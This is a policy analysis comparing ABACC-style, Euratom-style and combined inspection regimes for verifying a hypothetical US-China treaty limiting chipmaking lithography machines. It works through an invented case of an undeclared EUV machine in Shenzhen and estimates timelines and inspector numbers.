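Few proposals name ABACC or Euratom as a model for AI. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the four-party agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA among its references. In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues mention the European Coal and Steel Community, which is closely related to Euratom, but as an example of countries pooling resources. The usual model is the IAEA. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls it the most frequently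 cited model for international AI governance, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, mentions it alongside bodies for civil aviation, climate science and particle physics. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, with their inspectorates, as the strongest precedents.

The most likely reason is that most of these writers have a worldwide treaty in mind, whereas ABACC has only two members. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by Robinson for a UN-convened agency by 2028, with talks between the United States and China starting at once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favours an international agency but considers it more likely that an agency would be made up of American allies and exclude China, in which case it could not inspect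 SMIC.

One exception is *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which suggests that a US-China agreement could borrow from the START treaties on nuclear arms. It adds that two-party agreements can avoid gridlock but may collapse after an outside event such as the invasion of Ukraine. However, a two-member commission that had to vote could still become gridlocked.

The nuclear inspection model fits lithography machines better than it fits AI in general, because inspectors can count the machines. They can also measure uranium, but they have no comparable way to measure what an AI model can do, which is a common objection to an "IAEA for AI". According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a proposal that ignores this difference copies the institution without the knowledge that makes it work.

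### Do the arguments for an institution hold with two members?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala make the fullest case for institutional inspectors. They propose a new worldwide body, organised like the OPCW, that would rely first on continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports, cloud computing and data that companies volunteer. The technical model is the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network of 337 facilities. Inspectors would visit sites when the data showed an anomaly or a member asked, and would routinely visit the most important ones. They leave aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to this proposal.

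They accept that their argument about the difficulty of coordinating mutual inspections doesn't apply to two parties. Harack and colleagues likewise think institutions are most valuable for complicated arrangements among three or more states, and they take no position on whether an AI agreement needs an institution.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. In a treaty with only two members, this depends on whom the secretariat hires, because Beijing can dismiss a finding against SMIC as political if Americans worked on it. The argument is stronger for other audiences, such as the Dutch government, which would rather act on a joint report than on an American one.

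The Uppsala data also show that institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. Remote monitoring may not need an institution, though, since Washington and Moscow watched each other's missile plants for years without one. Two governments could put cameras on fab doors, but they would need a shared office, or at least a shared procedure, for reviewing the footage.

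Applying these proposals to two rivals strengthens the case for automatic challenges most. Certain anomalies in the data would trigger an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. In a lithography treaty, the triggers could include unusual electricity consumption at a fab, or an order for spare parts for a machine that isn't on the list. Negotiators would agree on the triggers before either side knew who would be inspected, which should be easier than voting on a particular suspect.

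However, the triggers would have to be precise. Suppose a computer checks 40 compliant fabs every week, and 1 percent of the checks raise a false alarm. That makes 2,080 checks and about 21 false alarms a year, slightly more than the MIRI draft's annual limit for one country. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, there would be about two. A sensible treaty might require a request for an explanation first and allow inspections only if the answer was unsatisfactory.

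In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the IAEA's tools individually and took no position on whether AI needs its own agency. The tool closest to a list of lithography machines is the agency's physical inventory listing, an itemised account of the nuclear material at a plant. Krawec's AI version would list the hardware in a data centre. She rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central body that can compel companies to report. Two governments wouldn't need such a body, because each could order its own companies to report, as Argentina and Brazil do, and exchange the results in confidence.

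Krawec rates a database of public information highest, and nobody needs permission to build one. The IAEA's database collects news, journal articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day sorting the results. A similar database for lithography could track listings of second-hand machines, government tenders and job advertisements for service engineers. Krawec also suggests a research programme on verification that includes the United States and China, perhaps within an existing initiative of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China doesn't belong to the OECD, so another host might be better.

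### Cross-inspection with a joint secretariat

In the simplest combination, each country still inspects the other, but the inspectors report to a joint secretariat, as they do in ABACC. The secretariat would hold the declarations, choose the teams and evaluate their reports, with an American and a Chinese officer sharing each job. Both officers would see each report at the same time, so Washington couldn't keep an anomaly at SMIC secret while it bargained for something else. The secretariat would also keep records of what earlier teams had found at each fab.

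A technical body could also protect commercial secrets if it kept exposure logs and photographs in its office and gave the governments only its conclusions and the evidence behind any anomaly. The MIRI rule that the technical body must pass on everything would remove this protection. Both governments would probably ask for that rule anyway, since neither would want to rely on a summary.

A rough calculation suggests that the secretariat should employ some of the inspectors itself. If it sent four people to each of 60 fabs for three days, four times a year, they would spend 2,880 inspector-days in the field. At ABACC's ratio of 2.3 days of total work for each day in the field, that comes to about 6,600 days. ABACC's listed inspectors each contributed about 12 days in 2024, so the secretariat would have to borrow around 540 specialists on the same terms. About 30 full-time inspectors, each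 working 220 days a year, could do the same work.

Pay is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the two governments could easily afford to exceed the usual international pay scales if they were willing to. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But 30 inspectors on $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, a tenth of the price of the cheapest EUV machine. With higher pay, the secretariat could borrow optics specialists when it needed them.

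A joint secretariat wouldn't prevent deadlock in the commission above it. The treaty could reduce the damage by letting the secretariat order visits on its own authority, up to an annual limit, so that the commission voted only on findings. Other countries would still have to trust an office that belonged entirely to the two governments it inspected.

### Cross-inspection with an outside check

Adding an outside body would answer that last objection. It would make its own measurements and reach its own conclusions, as the IAEA does alongside ABACC. If Washington and Beijing were overlooking each other's extra machines, the outside body might notice. If an American team exaggerated its findings, the outside body could give the Dutch and Japanese governments a second opinion before they acted.

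The outside body wouldn't have to repeat every inspection. If the two governments agreed to ignore hidden machines at five fabs, and the outside body had a one-in-ten chance of visiting any given fab each year, its chance of visiting at least one of the five would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, in one year and about 65 percent over two. These figures are upper limits on the chance of discovery, because a visit would reveal a hidden machine only if it was still there and the inspectors recognised it. Even so, those odds might make the two governments hesitate to collude.

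The outside body could also handle data that neither rival wants the other to see. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre in a neutral country that both sides inspect and jointly control, so that nothing goes in or out unless both agree. Each side can examine a program before it runs there. For example, SMIC could submit its exposure logs, and the program would output only how many wafers each machine had printed. Harack and colleagues warn that protecting such a building against the best state hackers raises security problems with no publicly known solution.

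Somebody would have to create this body, and it might take years to become useful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came more than a decade after the agency was founded. In earlier work from MIRI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, all of which is possible with existing technology. An outside body could start modestly by doing the same for lithography machines at fabs.

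The outside body's conclusion wouldn't break a tie in the commission, however. If it confirmed an American accusation and China rejected both the accusation and the finding, the commission would still be deadlocked, though other governments would know more about whom to believe.

### A joint inspectorate with neutral votes and makers' records

The most ambitious combination replaces national inspectors with permanent staff and adds neutral members to the commission, so that it can reach a finding when the United States and China disagree. The Netherlands and Japan would supply the sales and service records of ASML, Nikon and Canon, a role that none of these proposals gives them. Scher and colleagues would let countries with "specific leverage over AI development" join their Council, and both might qualify. But the Council would decide by consensus, so each new member would add a veto and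 make deadlock more likely.

The Netherlands and Japan could keep records without having a vote. China might accept data from two American allies if it could check the data. The treaty would have to oblige the two allies to keep supplying data even when export controls tightened, or a trade dispute could cut off the inspectors' best source.

China would also want to know that nobody had altered the records under American pressure. Harack and colleagues describe a technique that would help, called a cryptographic commitment. At the start of the treaty, ASML would combine each sales record with a secret random number, run the result through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, and give the strings to both governments. The random numbers would keep the strings from revealing anything useful about the sales. If inspectors later asked for a record, ASML would hand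 it over with its random number, and either government could confirm that the two produced the original string, which an altered record would not. This would prove that ASML hadn't changed its records since the treaty began, but not that they were accurate when it began.

The records would also limit how many machines a country could hide. If the makers' records showed 300 immersion machines in China and inspectors found 292, no more than eight of the recorded machines could be in hidden use. At the earlier upper estimate of 370,000 AI chips a year per machine, those eight could still make almost 3 million chips a year, so inspectors would need to trace every one. The makers' records would cover only imported machines, so China would have to provide equally detailed records of the machines its own companies build.

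## How would each design handle a suspected undeclared lithography machine?

In April 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, began meeting privately with ASML's senior executives and told them Washington was concerned that an EUV machine had reached China. Bloomberg broke the story on 19 June. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

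Lutnick's department did not reply when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Anonymous senior officials made the narrower charge that ASML had exported equipment related to EUV machines, including special gear for transporting them. They declined to show evidence, calling it sensitive. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) pointed out that they also did not say they had proof of an actual machine in China. ASML denies the narrower charge too.

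ASML also circulated a paper in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". According to Asia Times, ASML claims in the paper that 314 of its EUV machines are operating worldwide, 26 are out of service, and none of the 340 is in China. ASML says that it can automatically detect when a machine loses its connection and that customers can't move one without its help. Liu (2026) wrote in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some people in the industry ridiculed the American concern because the machine weighs about 180 tonnes and is transported in huge cargo planes.

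The allegation may still have some basis. People briefed on it called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded", according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. Many experts thought it very unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some believed that parts could have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers. The suspected machine could also be Chinese-made. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which had yet to make a working chip. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times suggested that American intelligence might have mistaken DUV equipment or loose parts for a complete EUV machine.

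The Dutch government has not acted on the claim. An internal note of 3 July, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), describes the Bloomberg article as sharing rumours. A week later, the trade minister told parliament that there was currently no reason for enforcement. He would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence (Sjoerdsma, 2026, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). No evidence appears to have become public since.

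The debate is now about export controls. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. In November the Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

Nobody had the right to go and look. Dutch officials enforce Dutch law in the Netherlands. American officials can ask to check exported goods in China, but China's commerce ministry arranges those visits. ASML's engineers visit its customers, but it has no EUV customers in China.

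Inspectors could have tested part of the allegation without entering China. If they had read the serial numbers of all 340 machines where ASML says they are, they could have ruled out a complete ASML machine in China. They would have needed access to fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. The 26 retired machines would have needed the closest checks, because a machine that is switched off can't report a lost connection. Even a perfect count would not have ruled out smuggled parts or a Chinese-built machine.

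### A building in Shenzhen

Suppose the United States and China have each agreed to declare all their EUV and immersion DUV machines, and China has declared no EUV machines. An engineer who has left his job in Shenzhen tells American officials that there is an EUV machine in a building next to a working fab. The case is invented, but most of the rules and times below come from the precedents.

Three bodies could handle it:

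- The ABACC-type body has only two members. It borrows inspectors from both governments and has a joint secretariat, under a commission of two Americans and two Chinese.
- The Euratom-type body has full-time inspectors, an executive that can outvote any member, and a court. Since none of this works with two members, assume that the Netherlands, Japan and several countries with no stake in the dispute have joined.
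- The combined design keeps American and Chinese inspectors and the joint secretariat. The secretariat must order a visit whenever either government asks, up to 20 a year in each country. ASML, Nikon and Canon supply their records, and a small outside body joins every such visit and publishes its own conclusion.

### From the tip to the request

With the ABACC-type body, the tip would stay in Washington while intelligence agencies decided whether sharing it would expose the engineer. If they decided against sharing it, the case would end. The decision can take a long time. In the real dispute, ASML had still received no evidence in early July, more than two months after Lutnick first raised the matter.

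A standing inspectorate would give the engineer another organisation to report to. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and say these could verify claims about chip production, among other things. An engineer in Shenzhen who talks to American officials could face an espionage charge. Talking to an organisation that China had joined would be safer if the treaty protected informants and Beijing kept to it, though he might reasonably doubt that Beijing would.

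The next step is to compare the story with the makers' records, which should take a day or two. The Euratom-type body could order ASML to produce its records because the Netherlands is a member. Under the combined design, the makers' records would already be on file. The records would show no EUV machine in China, which would be evidence against a sale by ASML but would not establish what was in the building.

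The ABACC-type body could only ask ASML for help, and ASML might hesitate for fear of Chinese penalties. The Economist reports that China recently gave itself the power to penalise foreign companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls. A treaty would have to state that giving records to inspectors does not count as such compliance.

In the ABACC-type body, the American commissioners would then ask their Chinese colleagues for a visit. The request might reach China's president in two or three days, as quickly as a similar complaint once travelled through ABACC. But the building is not on any list, and in 1996 one of ABACC's planners could not cite a legal right to enter such a place. Beijing could reply that there is nothing to inspect because the building contains nothing that China has to declare. If the Americans called a vote, it would tie, two to two. The case would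 most likely stop there, and Washington would still be convinced that it was right but have no way to show others why.

The Euratom-type body could order the inspection without anyone's permission, on the day its analysts finished reviewing the records. Its weak point is its own leaders, who may want much better evidence than one man's word before they send inspectors into China.

In the combined design, the United States would use one of its 20 requests. No vote could stop the visit, so the request would take a few hours. But the United States would have to name the building, and Chinese security officials might work out from that who had given the tip. The United States would therefore never make requests based on some tips, even under the most generous rules.

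### Getting into the building

An EUV machine is too large to dismantle and remove in a few days, which helps the inspectors. ASML says customers can't relocate one without the company's special handling procedures. That argument is weaker if anonymous American officials are right that ASML exported transport equipment to China, but even with the right equipment, removing a machine would take far longer than a night.

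An immersion DUV machine is easier to move, and a host could remove individual modules from either kind, so inspectors should watch the site's exits before they ask any questions. The combined design could borrow the MIRI draft's 24-hour watch on the site before the host has to open it, and the chemical weapons treaty's 108-hour limit on negotiating what inspectors may see inside. With two days for the records, inspectors would reach the suspected machine within about eight days of the secretariat receiving the tip.

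On paper, the Euratom-type body is faster. Its inspectors could enter the building within a day, though if China objected, getting a court order could add three days. But this timetable assumes that police in Shenzhen would enforce a foreign judge's order against a company their own government is protecting. China could also keep the inspectors out by classifying the building as military.

If Beijing consented to a visit by the ABACC-type body, the American team would need about three days to prepare and travel, assuming its members already held visas. The whole process, from the complaint to the team's arrival at the site, could take about a week. Beijing would probably consent if it had no undeclared machine at the site or had already hidden the machine.

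### Inside a working fab

The suspicious building is next to a fab, and the two may share a clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Visitors wear full-body suits and leave phones and ordinary paper outside. The fab could bar an inspector's camera to keep out dust or to protect secrets, and the inspector would have no good way to tell which. A treaty would therefore have to approve a set of cleaned and sealed instruments in advance.

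An inspection could expose real secrets, though. From the rows of machines, an inspector could work out how much a fab can make and where its bottlenecks are. Screens show process settings, and the masks, the master plates that hold the circuit patterns, contain customers' designs. A host can reasonably cover the screens and put the masks away, because an inspector doesn't need to see either to check a serial number. Covers over the machine itself are harder to agree on, because the modules underneath determine what it can do. Brazil's panels around its centrifuges caused a similar problem.

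Inspectors can learn a lot without entering the clean room. The main laser of an ASML EUV machine normally stands on the floor below, and the installation draws roughly a megawatt of power and needs a steady supply of hydrogen. A team that found none of this in the basement could probably rule out a working ASML EUV machine within a few hours. A Chinese design might look different, since Asia Times describes a team in Shanghai developing an EUV light source around a more compact solid-state laser. Immersion machines are also harder to recognise from below, because the purified water they use runs throughout a fab.

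If inspectors find a machine, they next need to establish where it came from. ASML can match the serial numbers on its machines to a buyer, but a careless check could miss a copied serial-number plate. If a hidden machine in Shenzhen carried the number of a declared one in Wuhan, each would look correct on its own. Inspectors would have to visit both on the same day, or rely on tamper-evident tags they had already fixed to the declared machine.

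A Chinese-built machine would have no ASML number or service log. Its records would belong to the company that built it, which might be the company under suspicion. A machine assembled from smuggled parts could leave some evidence, because the number on a single ASML module might lead inspectors to the customer or supplier that lost it. The American Enterprise Institute paper treats this kind of smuggling as a real risk but says that assembling a machine from separate parts is much harder than buying a complete one.

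The owner will want to keep its equipment running throughout. Nuclear inspectors can seal a container of uranium and come back in three months, but a lithography machine earns nothing while it is sealed. On the earlier upper estimate, an immersion machine yields about 42 usable AI chips an hour. At an assumed $5,000 per chip, stopping it would cost about $210,000 an hour, or about $5 million a day. The actual loss would usually be smaller, because a fab can make up lost production on other machines.

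Routine visits could take place while immersion machines are already stopped for maintenance, which they need about every six months. A challenge inspection can't wait that long, so the accusing government might have to pay for lost production if the machine turned out to have been declared. Otherwise, either government could use its annual inspection requests to slow down the other's best fabs.

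The fear of spying also affects how much each design's inspectors can learn inside the building. A manager at SMIC has more to lose from an American chip engineer standing beside his machines than from a career inspector, so he would cover more of his equipment and answer fewer questions. The ABACC-type body's inspectors would therefore have the strongest motive to search but would see the least. Under the combined design, the American inspector could read the serial plate while the outside body's staff examined the exposure logs and told both governments only how many hours the machine had run. This protects the fab's secrets only if the outside body can keep its own computers secure.

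### What did they find?

Suppose the inspectors get in and find a large EUV machine without an ASML nameplate. Chinese officials say that it is a research machine and has never printed a working chip. It resembles the prototype that Reuters described, and if there is any EUV machine in China, a home-built one is probably the most likely kind. Whether China should have declared it depends on how the treaty defines a lithography machine, and negotiators could easily have left prototypes out of the definition.

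In the ABACC-type body, the inspectors would write their report within days, and the secretariat would evaluate it. The two American commissioners would call the machine undeclared, and the two Chinese commissioners would disagree. Under rules like ABACC's, disputes over what the agreement means go to diplomats, who have no deadline. The only formal penalty is for the United States to suspend or end the agreement, which would be a large loss over a prototype that produces nothing. Washington might well keep the agreement in force and trust the next Chinese declaration less.

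The Euratom-type body could reach a finding, because its executive can outvote China, but it would be slow. In the Lingen case, where nobody disputed the facts, 11 weeks passed between the company's report and the Commission's decision, and almost three more weeks before the outside administrators started work. The court's final judgment came more than two years after the decision. A dispute over the definition of a prototype would be harder to settle. In the meantime, the inspectorate could order the company to switch the machine off, but it would again need Chinese officials to enforce the order. The Sellafield dispute suggests that a government that is determined to resist, or just slow, can leave such an order unfulfilled for years.

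In the combined design, the outside body would publish its conclusion, say within 30 days, describing the machine and stating whether it could print chips. It could do this without judging whether China had broken the treaty, a question on which the commission would probably tie. The treaty could therefore require that, by default, any unlisted machine be added to the list, tagged, fitted with a usage meter and counted towards the country's limit until the commission agrees otherwise.

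China might accept such a mild consequence, but it would make hiding machines attractive, since a country that is caught only has to do what it should have done in the first place. Counting a hidden machine more than once would remedy this. If inspectors have a chance *p* of finding it and it then counts as *m* machines, the country gains one machine with probability 1 − *p* and loses *m* − 1 with probability *p*. The average gain is (1 − *p*) − *p*(*m* − 1), or 1 − *pm*, so a country loses on average by hiding a machine once *m* is larger than 1/*p*. If inspectors find one hidden machine in four, each would have to count as more than four. That is a heavy penalty for a clerical error, so the rule would need an exception for machines that the owner reports before anyone asks.

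China could still refuse to let anyone attach the tag. The United States would then be free to suspend its own obligations, as it would under the ABACC-type body. But the Dutch and Japanese governments could read an outside body's description of the machine before deciding whether to support the United States.

### The same charge against the United States

In the reverse case, Chinese officials say that an American fab in Arizona is running an EUV machine missing from the American declaration.

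This charge should be much easier to check, because American chipmakers buy EUV machines openly and ASML installs them. ASML says it knows where all of them are. Under the Euratom-type or combined design, comparing its list with the American declaration would take a day. Under the ABACC-type body, China would have no right to see the list, while the United States could probably get it from ASML with a little pressure. China therefore needs guaranteed access to the makers' records more than the United States does, although it also has more reason to suspect them.

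China would also depend less on informants, because American chipmakers announce new fabs, apply for building permits and advertise for engineers. China could base a request on these public documents, with no source to protect.

Entry to a US site would be slower than in Shenzhen because the company could go to court. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection that the site's owner refuses. A 1998 law also allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Congress would surely want similar conditions in a lithography treaty. A judge might then have to decide whether a Chinese tip amounted to probable cause, which could take days or, with appeals, months.

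The Euratom-type body would also need Congress to pass a law giving the lithography court's orders force before the first inspection. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts without legislation from Congress, and the same would apply to an order from a lithography court. A later Congress could repeal the law.

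If a US court delayed an inspection, Beijing would find it hard to tell whether the judge was acting independently or the US government was using the court as an excuse. It would also notice that SMIC could not delay an American inspection by suing the Chinese government. The treaty could reduce the problem by requiring every owner to consent to inspections in advance, as a condition of buying or keeping a machine. The deadline should still bind the government, so that a host that had not opened the site in time would be in breach even if a court case was still pending.

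Inside the fab, the precautions are much the same, with the roles reversed. The Senate's 1997 conditions also barred inspectors from sending chemical samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. If Congress treated exposure logs the same way, the two countries could not copy ABACC's practice of analysing each country's samples in the other. The combined design could still work, because the outside body's staff could read the logs in Arizona. If the fab made chips for the Pentagon, Washington would be tempted, as Beijing would, to call it a military site.

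The votes would fall the same way, with the commission tied in the ABACC-type and combined designs and the United States outvoted in the Euratom-type body. The consequences would differ more. The United States could respond to a finding against SMIC by pressing the Dutch government to cut off ASML's services. China could ask for the same after a finding against an American fab, but the Dutch would almost certainly refuse. China could suspend its own obligations or restrict exports such as rare earths, but the countries that supply the machines would probably give it little help. An automatic deduction from the American limit would therefore help China more than a right to request sanctions that other governments would almost certainly not impose.

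### How many inspectors would this take?

In 1995, each ABACC inspection took 4.7 inspector-days in the field and 10.3 in all, counting preparation and reports. If the treaty covered 100 fabs in the two countries and inspectors made routine visits to each one four times a year, the 400 inspections would take about 1,900 inspector-days in the field and 4,100 in all at that rate. About 21 full-time inspectors could do this if each worked 200 days a year. It would take almost 200 borrowed inspectors if each worked about 21 days a year, as ABACC's did in 1995.

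The true figure would be higher. An average of 4.7 days means two people on site for a little over two days, which is enough for a small nuclear laboratory but very short for a fab with dozens of lithography machines, each with several modules to check. The earlier estimate for 60 fabs assumed four people on site for three days. On that assumption, 100 fabs would require about 11,000 days of work, or 55 inspectors.

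Challenge inspections would require more inspectors. If each government used all 20 of its annual requests and each visit took eight people five days, the visits would add 1,600 person-days in the field. At ABACC's 1995 ratio of field days to total working days, that is about 3,500 person-days, or 18 more inspectors. Watching a single factory gate around the clock, with two people on each of three shifts, would take another 11. The total would be 84 inspectors, four times the first estimate and about half as many as Euratom employed in 2014. That excludes interpreters and the analysts who compare serial numbers with the makers' records.

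### The six steps side by side

The times below are estimates from the precedents and assumptions used in the two cases.

| Step | ABACC-type body | Euratom-type body | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | A government holds it, perhaps for months, and may never share it | Inspectorate can receive it directly and check makers' records in a day or two | Secretariat checks makers' records in a day or two, if a government or informant comes forward |
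| Request | Commissioners ask the host, in two or three days; the host can refuse | Inspectorate orders the visit the same day; its leaders may hesitate | Either government triggers it within hours, up to 20 a year; fear of exposing a source may prevent it |
| Entry | Rival's inspectors arrive in about a week; consent or visas can stop them | Staff enter in one to four days; local police, missing legislation or a military label can stop them | Mixed team enters in up to about six days; the host can breach the deadline |
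| Examination | Rival's inspectors take a few days; the host covers a lot and makers' records are optional | Staff take a few days and can demand logs; the host can withhold them | Inspectors read the plates and outside staff the logs, in a few days; covers can hide modules |
| Finding | Commission may tie and never reach one | Executive decides by majority in about 11 weeks or more; appeals can take years | Outside body reports in 30 days; the commission may still tie |
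| Consequence | Injured state suspends or ends the agreement, or does nothing | Inspectorate gives orders to the company or state; the host can stall for years | Machine counts against the limit at once; the host can refuse the tag, and the other side can then suspend |
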